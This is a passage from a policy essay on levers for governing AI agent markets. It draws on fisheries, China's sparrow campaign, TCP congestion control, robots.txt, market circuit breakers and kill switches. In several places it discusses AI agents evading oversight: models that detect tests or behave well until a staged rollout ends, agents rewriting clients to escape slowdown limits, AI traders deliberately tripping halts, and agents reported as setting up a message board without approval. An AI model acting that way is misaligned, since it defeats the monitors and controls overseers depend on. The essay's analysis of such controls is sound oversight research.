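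Ten years later the record had hardly improved. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters counted more than 100 attempts, most of which had never produced an experiment. He now blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who wouldn't admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a trial. He later complained in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that although California's law on marine reserves required an adaptive approach, the people who had helped choose the sites showed little interest in monitoring whether the reserves worked.

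Both the cases and the diagnosis come from one man, but he helped invent the method, so any bias should have led him to count more successes. *Adaptive management of biological systems*, a structured literature review, also concludes that the method has arguably improved biodiversity only rarely.

### The campaign against sparrows

In 1958 China's government set out to exterminate sparrows nationwide because they ate grain. Scientists had warned Mao Zedong that sparrows also eat insects, which make up as much as 70 to 80% of young birds' diet. The biologist Zhu Xi cited a Prussian campaign of 1744 that had ended in pest outbreaks, and asked for more research. Mao went ahead without a trial run. People smashed nests and banged pots until exhausted birds fell from the sky, and within two years sparrows had almost vanished. The official count was about two billion dead sparrows, but local officials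 had reasons to inflate it.

The same incentives led local officials to exaggerate their harvests, so the government couldn't tell from their reports that the policy was failing. The state raised its grain quotas in the counties where the loss of sparrows did the most damage. Mao ended the killing in March 1960, and China reportedly had to import 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, studied the campaign as a natural experiment. They scored each county on how well its climate and terrain suit sparrows, then compared harvests in high- and low-scoring counties before and after 1958. For each standard deviation increase in suitability, rice output fell by an extra 5.3% and wheat by an extra 8.7%. They attribute to the campaign about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields during the famine and nearly two million deaths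 between 1959 and 1961. Sweet potato output rose in the counties that suited sparrows best. This fits the locust explanation, because sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts do less damage, but the government had also begun letting farmers grow them for themselves.

These figures are much less certain than they look. Given the standard errors, the extra fall in output could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 10% for rice and about 3% to 14% for wheat. Nobody had counted sparrows before the campaign, so the scores rely on modern sightings, and there are no good records of insect outbreaks. Other policies of the time, such as forced collective farming, also cut harvests. Frank and colleagues found that controlling for several of these hardly changed their results, but turning a difference between counties into a national death toll still takes further assumptions. In VoxDev's *The Four Pests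 campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), co-author Shaoda Wang puts the toll at more than two million, or about 6% of famine deaths. Estimates of total famine deaths range from 16.5 to 45 million, so two million could be anywhere from 4 to 12%.

If China had spared the sparrows in a few dozen counties and sent outsiders to weigh the harvest there, it might have learned after one season that killing them was a mistake. After 1978, China's leaders moved towards trying policies in a few places first.

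### Trials on AI agents

The operator of an agent market could introduce a fee, or a new kind of agent, to 1% of the market and double that share at each stage only if the indicators stayed healthy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, recommend this kind of graduated rollout for studying how AI affects users' mental health, and compare it to a clinical trial. Each stage has to last longer than the lag between a change and its effect on the indicators. If each stage takes four weeks, going from 1% to everyone takes 28 weeks.

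A comparison group is harder to arrange when agents deal with one another. Suppose half the agents in a network are charged a fee, and they cut their messages from 10 an hour to 7. The network is now less busy, so the other agents raise theirs from 10 to 12. The gap between the groups is five messages, but average traffic has fallen by only half a message. The operator can avoid this problem by charging the fee in some separate markets and not in others, but each market then counts as one observation, however many agents it holds. If traffic varies between markets with a standard deviation of 20%, a comparison of ten markets with ten others can detect only a difference of about 18% or more.

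Small trials can also miss effects that appear only in large groups, as Walters and Hilborn feared on the Fraser. Simulated societies could help, because an operator can run thousands of agents, then restart them with one rule changed. As with catch rules, the aim would be to find a lever that works across many possible populations, including some whose agents collude. The simulation can use the same models that will be in the market, an advantage that fishery simulations lack. But computing power limits how many starting conditions anyone can try, and somebody, or more likely another AI system, has to read what the agents did. Giving the agents real internet access would make the results more informative, but accidents could then cause harm outside the simulation.

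Brunnermeier's warning about models that detect tests also applies to simulations, and Bengio and colleagues list as a priority tests that still work on such models. A staged release has an advantage over a simulation because it takes place in a real market. An agent could still behave well until the release was complete, but only if it had information about the stages and its goals depended on what came after them.

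New model versions complicate both methods. Cod in 2026 are much the same as cod in 1990, but a developer may replace an AI model before a 28-week rollout ends. The operator could permanently exempt a few markets from the fee and compare them with the rest to check whether the fee still works with each new version, though only after that version had arrived.

The most serious objection is that some harm can't be undone. The fishery trial was worth $14 million because the manager could go back to the usual catch. A 1% chance of permanently losing $1.4 billion would cancel that gain. A trial without a serious accident doesn't rule out such a risk. If 1,000 agents run for a month without one, the monthly rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per 1,000 agents, or 3,000 accidents a month among a million agents. The trial is even weaker evidence if the agents share a model, because they may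 all fail together. Staged release therefore suits levers that the operator can move back, such as fees and caps. It offers little protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can copy them on the first day and nobody can recall the copies.

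## Rules that every participant runs: the internet's case

Nobody can recall software once millions of people have copied it, but this can also help an authority. Since 1988, computers all over the world have run much the same rule for sending data more slowly when the internet gets busy. No law requires the rule, and almost no computer owners know it exists. The lever here is a default in software that the participants run themselves.

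### The collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A page of 1,000 characters that had taken a quarter of a second to send now took more than three minutes. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, call this the first of a series of "congestion collapses" and trace much of the cause to the senders' software.

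Routers, the machines that forward packets, queue packets when a link is busy and discard them when the queue is full. A sender that gets no confirmation within a set time sends the packet again. On busy links the confirmations came late, so senders resent packets that were still on their way, and the copies made the queues longer. The standard timer could handle loads only up to about 30% of capacity. In one test, a computer sent some of its data five times.

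Jacobson and Karels improved the timer and limited each sender's *window*, the number of packets it may have in transit without confirmation. The sender adjusts the window in three steps:

1. It starts with one packet and adds one for each confirmation, which doubles the window every round trip.
2. When a packet goes missing, it drops back to one packet and doubles again, but only up to half of its previous window.
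3. From there it adds one packet per round trip until another goes missing.

A sender that loses a packet at a window of 16 therefore restarts at 1, doubles to 2, 4 and 8, then rises by one each round trip to 9, 10, 11 and so on. If a round trip takes a tenth of a second, the window is back at 16 after 1.1 seconds. Later versions usually skip the restart and continue from half the old window. The sender speeds up only as confirmations arrive, so it can't keep accelerating on stale information.

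The rule cuts a sender's rate much faster than it raises it because a link is easy to overload and slow to recover. Once a queue has formed, it shrinks only while data arrives more slowly than the link can send it on.

Jacobson and Karels tested the change with four computers sending at once over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. With the old software, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used the whole link.

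### How halving evens out the shares

The same rule tends to divide a link fairly, even though no sender knows how fast the others are sending. Chiu and Jain (1989) explained why in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*. In their model, each sender receives only one bit per step, indicating whether the link is overloaded.

Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 10. Each adds 1 to its rate at every step until the total exceeds 10, and then both halve their rates.

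| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Link overloaded | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| After halving | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Link overloaded again | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| After halving | 2.25 | 3.75 | 1.5 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. If the senders subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap would stay at 6. If they multiplied their rates to raise them as well as to lower them, B would always send seven times as much as A.

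The model assumes that everyone gets the same signal at the same time. Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, describe this as a well-known unrealistic assumption. If A is sending at 3 and B at 9, a real router might discard only A's packet. A would then fall to 1.5 while B stayed at 9, widening the gap. In Jacobson and Karels' own test, two senders got 8 kilobytes a second and the other two got 4.5, because the receiving computers confirmed packets differently. They concluded that senders can keep the total within capacity, but only routers have enough information to share it fairly.

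The rule also shares a link evenly among connections, regardless of who opened them, so a program that opens four connections against somebody else's one gets about 80% of the link.

### Why people followed a voluntary rule

Jacobson and Karels put their changes into the TCP software of Berkeley Unix, which manufacturers copied, so most users got the rule with their operating system. Removing it would have meant rewriting part of that system, which few people could do.

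The new software also helped whoever installed it. In a test of a single connection, starting slowly more than doubled the useful data rate, from about 7 to 16 kilobytes a second, because the sender stopped wasting the link's capacity on repeats. One computer could adopt the rule without waiting for anyone else, because overloaded routers already discarded packets and those losses served as the warning signal. The scheme that Chiu and Jain had helped design, by contrast, needed a new bit in every packet and a change to every router.

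A computer could still get a larger share of the link by breaking the rule. Suppose B ignores the warnings and holds its rate at 7, while A follows the rule. A will rise to 4, overload the link, halve to 2 and start again, so it averages 3. Jacobson and Karels hoped that routers would eventually discard most of a misbehaving computer's packets, but they left this to future work. For many years, computers followed the rule mainly because hardly anyone who could rewrite TCP had much to gain from doing so.

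### Newer algorithms that take more

Google had both the skill and the motive, because it sends a great deal of video. In 2016 it published a new algorithm called BBR, which it made the default for YouTube and its other services. BBR has a legitimate purpose, which is to avoid the delays that older algorithms cause in everybody's video calls and games by sending faster and faster until a queue is full. BBR instead estimates how fast the link is and how long data would take to cross an empty path, and sends at the matching speed.

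*Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) showed that a single BBR connection took about 40% of a link it shared with 16 ordinary ones. Each of the others got less than 4%, when an equal share would have been 6%.

The reason lies in a safety limit. BBR never has more packets in transit than twice its estimated speed multiplied by its estimated delay. Suppose a router's long queue holds *q* packets and the link passes on *c* packets a second. If the ordinary connections together hold a share *p* of the queue, BBR gets the remaining speed, (1 − *p*)*c*. Every ten seconds BBR almost stops sending, to measure the delay of an empty path. But the other connections don't stop, so it measures a queue of *pq* packets and a delay of *pq*/*c*. Its limit is therefore

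2 × (*pq*/*c*) × (1 − *p*)*c* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

BBR sends more until its own packets in the queue, (1 − *p*)*q*, reach that limit, which happens when *p* is one half. The pauses then lower its average share towards the observed 40%. The number of other connections doesn't appear in the calculation, so BBR takes about the same share when competing with sixteen as with one. When Ware and colleagues doubled the safety limit, BBR's share rose to about 75%, as their model predicts.

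Later versions of BBR are better, but they still have trouble sharing a network with CUBIC, the usual default in Linux. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, found that the original BBR's advantage over CUBIC is largest when few connections use BBR, and that the newer versions reduce the swings between the two algorithms but lose some fairness or responsiveness. In the Wi-Fi tests in *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025), version 1 dominated CUBIC and version 2 often gave way to it. With version 3, the two alternately surged and collapsed.

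When an algorithm's advantage shrinks as more people adopt it, the last holdouts have little reason to switch. Consistent with this, *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) predicted that BBR was unlikely to replace CUBIC completely in the near future.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, updated its guidance on congestion control algorithms in March 2025. Duke and Fairhurst's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* requires the community to consider whether a proposal harms existing traffic, including by adding delay or losses. Duke and Fairhurst note that the first version of BBR failed this test because it caused excessive packet loss. Under the guidance, experimental algorithms should not be defaults, and people should use them only where they can measure the effects and switch them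 off. But the guidance sets no numerical thresholds, and the IETF can't stop anyone from ignoring it. Duke and Fairhurst concede that deployment "is not, in fact, gated" by publication of a standard. CUBIC was the Linux default for years before the IETF made it a proposed standard in 2023.

Anyone who ships widely used software can therefore move the lever. BBR weakened the fair division of the link, which had always depended on everyone running similar rules. It didn't bring back the collapse of 1986, partly because it has its own limit on packets in transit.

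### Signed routes and longer addresses

Other voluntary rules have spread much more slowly. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and for a long time they had no reliable way to check these announcements. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally drew in much of the world's YouTube traffic.

The remedy is for the holder of a block of addresses to sign a record of which network may announce it, and for other networks to discard announcements that contradict the record. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, reports that 60.3% of routes for IPv4 addresses had valid records in February 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. But only 26.6% of the places APNIC tests from were behind networks that discard invalid routes.

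Signing takes little effort and protects the signer's own addresses, while filtering mostly protects other people, and an operator that gets it wrong may cut off its own customers. A newer kind of record helps networks check a route's path as well as its origin, but it is at a very early stage. APNIC (2026) found it for about 0.5% of networks.

Filtering can spread quickly once a few large carriers turn it on, because the smaller networks behind them are then protected too. Which participants agree with a rule may therefore matter more than how many do.

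Huston (2025) recalls in *How We Measure* that by 1990 engineers expected the internet to run out of one important class of addresses in 1994. IPv6, the replacement for the original IPv4 addresses, offers vastly more of them, but a computer that has only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Early adopters therefore had to keep running IPv4 as well. Meanwhile, networks learned to share one IPv4 address among many customers, which eased the shortage.

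In April 2026, more than thirty years after that warning, Google's measure of the share of users with IPv6 first reached 50%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the worldwide figure at 42%, because it weights each country by its estimated number of internet users. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that IPv6 carried only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. That figure probably understates IPv6 use, since big video services keep copies of their videos inside internet providers' networks, and much of their traffic never crosses an exchange.

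APNIC rejects the idea that IPv6 has failed and argues that firms with working IPv4 networks had good reasons to wait. Newer operators such as India's Reliance Jio often found it cheaper to start with IPv6. Both points are reasonable, but they show that the rule spread when it suited each network, and that process is poorly suited to an authority that needs quick adoption.

### AI visitors and robots.txt

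A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but the file doesn't block them. Search engines had reason to respect it because they wanted to keep sites' goodwill, and site owners let them in because searches brought readers. AI has weakened that bargain. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew study in which 900 Americans clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't, though Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

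Site owners rarely write their own rules against AI. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in five European countries. The share that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. When a website platform opted its customers out by default, 60 to 95% of its sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. The overall rates are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from a crawler that some sites block, but the effect of defaults is far too large to be explained by this.

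Defaults are therefore powerful, but they don't reliably show what people want. Platform defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, and many of those owners may never have seen the setting. That weakens human direction, since AI companies can't tell from the file whether the owner chose to opt out.

It is harder to say how often AI bots ignore robots.txt. The most quoted figures come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge these bots and benefits from alarm about the problem. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13% of AI bot requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% earlier. Digiday reported that the figure was 30% by the fourth quarter, and 42% for ChatGPT. For the first half of 2026, TollBit counted bots instead of requests. About 15% of the bots that fetch single pages for AI assistants reached pages that European sites had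 told them to avoid, according to PPC Land (2026).

These figures seem to contradict academic studies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites work showing that crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the files as written. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that the major AI crawlers generally comply, and that some apparent violations come from other bots using a false name.

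Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a robot. Crawlers that collect training data work through the web on their own schedule, but an assistant may fetch one page because a person has just asked about it. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity say robots.txt may not apply to such visits. Anthropic says its bots respect the file in both cases. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, whatever the company's policy. Robots.txt dates from a time when the difference hardly mattered, and AI companies have resolved the ambiguity mostly in their own favour.

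Some site owners now block AI companies' crawlers and agents instead of using a text file to ask them to stay away. An AI company can ignore the file, but it has to deliberately evade a block to get past it. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, which handles their traffic and can refuse visitors before they reach the site. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked both training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements on newly added domains.

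Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a publisher's own traffic. PPC Land cites researchers at Rutgers and Wharton who found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic after blocking these crawlers with robots.txt.

### Where agent protocols could carry a limit

Agents are beginning to get shared rules of their own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, lets agents from different companies find one another and work together. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, argue that these protocols, together with proposals at the IETF for identifying agents, are starting to form an "authority layer" for the internet. They want this layer to show which agent is acting, who authorised it, what it may do and for how long, and to let people withdraw that permission. Otherwise,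 they warn, agents could be able to work together everywhere with no shared way to hold anyone accountable.

For AI agents, the closest match to TCP would be a slowdown rule. Developers mostly build agents with ready-made software kits, and a kit could halve an agent's request rate whenever a server signaled that it was busy. Owners would have some reason to leave the rule on, since a busy server refuses their requests anyway. But like TCP, which shares capacity among connections rather than users, the rule would share it among agents rather than owners, so an owner could get more by running more agents. As with caps on agents' payments, a fair limit requires knowing which agents belong to the same owner.

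MCP's permission system builds on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without revealing their password. If permissions expired after 24 hours by default, an agent would lose access within a day after its owner stopped renewing its permission. Shortening the default to one hour would cut that delay for every agent at once, but it would require 24 times as many renewals, or 240,000 a day for 10,000 agents. Computers can easily handle that many if no person has to approve each one, but then an agent whose owner has forgotten about it will keep renewing its permission.

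A protocol could also limit how many times a task can be passed from one agent to another. Every internet packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router that brings it to zero discards the packet, so lost packets can't circulate forever. Suppose each agent hands parts of a task to three others. After five rounds, 364 agents are working on it, and after ten rounds there are 88,573. A default limit of five rounds would prevent most of that growth. An agent could evade the limit by starting a new chain with a fresh counter, unless each request carried a signed record of where the task began.

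All of this depends on somebody checking, and experience with signed routes suggests that companies may readily issue credentials for their agents while far fewer refuse visitors without them. Cloudflare is in a good position to change that. It has proposed that companies passing on an agent's requests should state which firm operates the agent and how that firm will use the content. Such a statement is easy to fake, but a company that Cloudflare catches lying could lose its trusted status across a fifth of the web. However, people who now browse anonymously through an agent might lose that option, and a few private gatekeepers would hold a great deal of power.

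Changing a default would take fewer people's agreement than switching to IPv6 did. The maintainers of MCP and A2A can revise the specifications, but firms with widely used software can change defaults without them, as CUBIC showed. Server operators can also impose limits on their own, as Cloudflare does.

The comparison with 1988 is weakest where it assumes that participants will keep the software they were given. Few people could rewrite TCP then, but a capable coding agent could write itself a client without the slowdown rule in minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents set up their own message board without approval. A limit that an agent applies to itself may be enough to prevent accidental overload, but if the agent gains by breaking the limit, the other party to the exchange has to enforce it.

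### Why the timing matters

Around 1990, the internet was doubling in size every year. At that rate, a new default that ships only with new machines reaches half of all machines after one year and seven-eighths after three. In a network that has stopped growing and replaces a tenth of its machines each year, the same default reaches 10% after one year and 27% after three.

Agent traffic is growing much faster than the early internet did. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm HUMAN that traffic from agents that act on websites, for example by filling in forms, rose by 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold. The percentage means little alone because the base was so small, but if growth continued at that rate, software released today would account for nearly all agent traffic a year from now, and its defaults would spread equally fast whether they were good or bad. Tomašev and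 colleagues warn that if common standards make agents very cheap to connect, adoption could outrun the safety measures meant to accompany it.

Companies can update agent software more easily than 1980s manufacturers could update a computer, but agreements between different companies' software are much harder to change, because a new feature does nothing until both sides support it. It would therefore be sensible to include places for adjustable limits in the protocols now, even if nobody knows the right numbers. For example, a busy web server can already include in its reply the number of seconds a visitor should wait, and its operator can change that number at any time without asking anyone to install new software.

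## Emergency stops and partitions

A busy web server can signal one visitor to wait. In an emergency, an authority may want everyone to wait at once, or to stop a problem in one part of a system from spreading to the rest.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically pauses activity when an indicator crosses a limit. It needs an indicator that moves early, a limit that the indicator rarely crosses on ordinary days, and authority over every place where the activity could continue. Something also has to improve during the pause, or the trouble will resume when the activity does. A *kill switch* lets someone shut down an agent, a class of agents or a whole market until further notice. It has to reach every running copy, and people must be able to manage without whatever it turns off. *Segmentation* divides a system into parts so that trouble in one doesn't spread to the others. The boundaries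 have to hold under pressure, and each part must be able to work alone.

Lag makes all three harder to use. Suppose the number of agents joining a harmful pattern doubles every ten seconds, and the indicator runs a minute behind. When the reading reaches 100 agents, 6,400 have already joined. To stop the pattern at 100, the authority would have to set the limit at one or two agents, which ordinary activity would cross all the time.

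### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated jointly and traced the fall to automated selling of E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index.

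One investor had set a program to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Volume was a poor indicator of how many people wanted to buy, because high-frequency trading firms were buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds. This raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next, but if reselling among trading firms raises the volume to 20,000, it sells 1,800.

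The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51. The blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the inquiry's explanation that a pause gives people time to rethink and algorithms time to reset. The timing supports this, but buyers might have returned around then anyway.

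The pause covered only the futures. Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that many trading firms had their own automatic pauses. When many of these firms stopped trading at once, hardly anyone was left to buy individual shares, and some traded for a cent. The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered because it required a 10% fall, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that large would not have stopped trading.

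Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). In 2013 they also lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt to a 7% fall. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

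Pausing shares individually can cause trouble too. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Most of the paused securities were funds that hold baskets of shares, and with so many pauses, traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth.

### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

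On January 4, the first trading day, the first halt lasted from 13:12 to 13:27, according to HKEX's official *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that prices fell again when trading resumed and that the market closed for the day at 13:33. On January 7, the first halt came about 12 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day around 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

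A spokesman for the regulator, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said it had done more harm than good. Analysts said the triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of 2.1% was enough to close the Chinese market for the day. Under the US rules, prices must fall another 6.5% after the first halt to reach the second trigger, a total fall of 13%, which stops trading for only 15 minutes. The US market closes for the day only if the total fall reaches 20%.

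Shanghai's main index rose 2% on the first day without the breaker. But the regulator had also announced new limits on share sales by large shareholders, and within three weeks the index had fallen to about 15% below its January 7 level. So the spokesman was probably right about the main cause.

### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may cause the fall it is meant to interrupt, because traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

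Suppose a fund needs cash today. Selling in a hurry costs it 1% more than selling gradually over the afternoon. If the market closes for the day before the fund has sold, it misses a payment, which costs it 5%. The fund should hurry if it thinks the chance of a closure is above 20%. As prices approach the level that triggers a closure, more funds decide the chance is that high, and their selling pushes prices closer still. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and being caught in it costs 1.25%, the fund should hurry only if it thinks the chance is above 80%. A short pause should therefore cause much less rushed selling than a closure for the day.

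Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theory of this kind in 1994. Evidence from real markets is mixed. In 2003 David Cho and colleagues reported that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared the upper limit on daily price changes, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit, where fear of being unable to sell should matter most. Henk Berkman and Onno Steenbeek found no magnet effect in Japanese share-index futures. At least one analysis of intraday prices found none even for China's breaker.

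The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7% and lasted 15 minutes. The index never reached the second trigger, though it closed 12% down on March 16. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

These halts are a weak test of the magnet effect. Three came within six minutes of the opening, after steep falls in overnight futures trading, so traders had little time to rush to sell before trading stopped. The contrast with China fits the idea that short halts and widely spaced triggers are safer, but the two markets differ in many other ways, including individual investors' share of trading.

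### Breakers and walls for AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents. The breakers would monitor indicators such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. After a small breach, the market would raise fees or limit requests for the fastest agents or for one sub-market. After a severe one, it would pause all non-essential agent activity until somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

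Tiered responses make false alarms less disruptive. Suppose the market checks an indicator every minute and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, or about 53 a year. If each false alarm stopped every agent for two hours while people investigated, the market would lose about 105 hours a year. If most of them only raised a fee for two hours, few people would mind.

Stopping agents is harder than stopping trades, because an agent may have handed parts of its task to agents elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a reliable record of all delegated work, and a procedure for resuming it safely if the stop was a mistake.

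They would also insulate the whole market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would reach outside data only through approved channels, and people would check outputs such as payments before they took effect. Inside the market, firewalls would separate sub-markets, so an agent that runs code could call one with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. A gateway could also separate the two agents in Franco and Gershenson's example, which are safe alone but unsafe together.

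The main difficulty is that every channel through which the market's agents affect the outside world can also let harm out, and the market is valuable only because of those channels. Tomašev and colleagues call this the *leakage problem* and concede that human checks may not keep up with the volume.

In a June 2026 speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a question for simulations that the Bank is developing with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, and did not propose introducing such a guardrail. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change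 quickly.

An authority that stops a market usually sees only part of what is happening. Nagaraj (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, includes this limit in a model of circuit breakers for agents. A breaker that responds to prices, for example, does not measure how much traders have borrowed, which largely determines how far a fall will spread.

### Gaming the halt and fearing the switch

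Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes. They give people time to work out what is going on and let slower buyers step in. But if AI traders understand the authority better than it understands them, they can exploit a halt rule too. They could strengthen the magnet effect, trip a halt on purpose to freeze out rivals, or take positions ahead of the auction that reopens the market.

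Suppose the market is down 4.8% and trading halts at 5%. An agent would earn $5 million from a halt because it would trap a rival, and pushing prices down costs the agent $1 million per tenth of a percentage point. It can therefore force a halt for $2 million. Now suppose the exchange secretly draws the trigger at random each morning from between 5% and 7%. Pushing the market until it halts would then cost $12 million on average, so the agent has no reason to do it. Brunnermeier recommends this kind of announced randomness elsewhere. It is only a partial defence, because if the market falls 6.8% on its own without a halt, forcing one costs at most $2 million.

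Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring system from agents to keep them from gaming it. Brunnermeier expects capable agents to work out hidden rules from the authority's behaviour. If he is right, a halt rule has to work even when every agent knows it.

Brunnermeier is more sceptical of a kill switch for AI trading and calls it an illusion. Traders often hold one position to offset possible losses on another, and a sudden shutdown would leave many of them holding only one of the two. Lenders would demand more collateral, and the algorithms that supply most offers to buy and sell would stop. Once an economy depends on AI trading, the authority may not dare to turn it off.

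An early warning would then be hard to act on. Suppose a shutdown costs $10 billion, and the authority sees a 20% chance that a fault will cause a $30 billion loss. The expected loss is $6 billion, so the authority waits. It will act only when the chance is above one in three, and by then the damage may have begun. If a fallback cut the cost of a shutdown to $2 billion, a shutdown would be worthwhile even at a 20% chance.

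### A human market as a fallback

Brunnermeier proposes providing that fallback in advance. One trading venue would handle slow, simple orders, and another would handle the fast orders that AI dominates. If AI trading failed, the authority could turn it off and temporarily open the boundary so that essential trades could move to the slower, human venue. He compares this design to a ship's watertight compartments.

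A separate human venue makes the market less efficient in ordinary times, with fewer people to trade with and less sharing of risk. By a common rule of thumb, the price impact of an order grows with the square root of its size relative to the market's volume. If the human venue handles 4% of all trading, an order that costs 0.1% in a single combined market will cost about 0.5% there. On trades of $1 billion a day, the extra 0.4% is $4 million a day, or about $1 billion a year. The venue would be worth that expense if it prevented a $25 billion loss once every 25 years.

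Few traders would pay the extra cost voluntarily, so the authority would probably have to subsidise the venue or require some trading to take place there. The venue would need regular use before a crisis, because people would otherwise lose the skill of trading without AI, much as drivers with satellite navigation forget how to find their way. Brunnermeier points to cash, which several central banks keep ready in case electronic payments fail. When card payments failed during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, people could pay only in cash. Breeden asks whether, in a cyberattack, one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022.

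The boundary between the venues could be hard to maintain. In 2010, traders who bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market within seconds. Traders would do the same between a human venue and an AI one unless the authority stopped them. Somebody would also have to distinguish human orders from AI orders, even though a person may be typing in what an AI recommended.

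### What makes AI advisers sell together

A breaker or partition may be unnecessarily drastic if a milder lever would stop agents from selling all at once. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested several such levers in a simulated market where AI agents manage people's savings.

The simulation uses 8,312 days of real returns from 20 large US companies. In the base case, agents hold 5% of the market. They are divided among AI providers in line with chatbot usage in September 2026, when the largest provider had 80.5%. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% of agents halve their holdings after losing 15%. Clients ask for new advice more often after big price moves, and agents carry out trades immediately.

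The agents' opinions are much less varied than their number suggests. Kohli calculates how many independent investors would show the same variety, when the number of clients is very large:

1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

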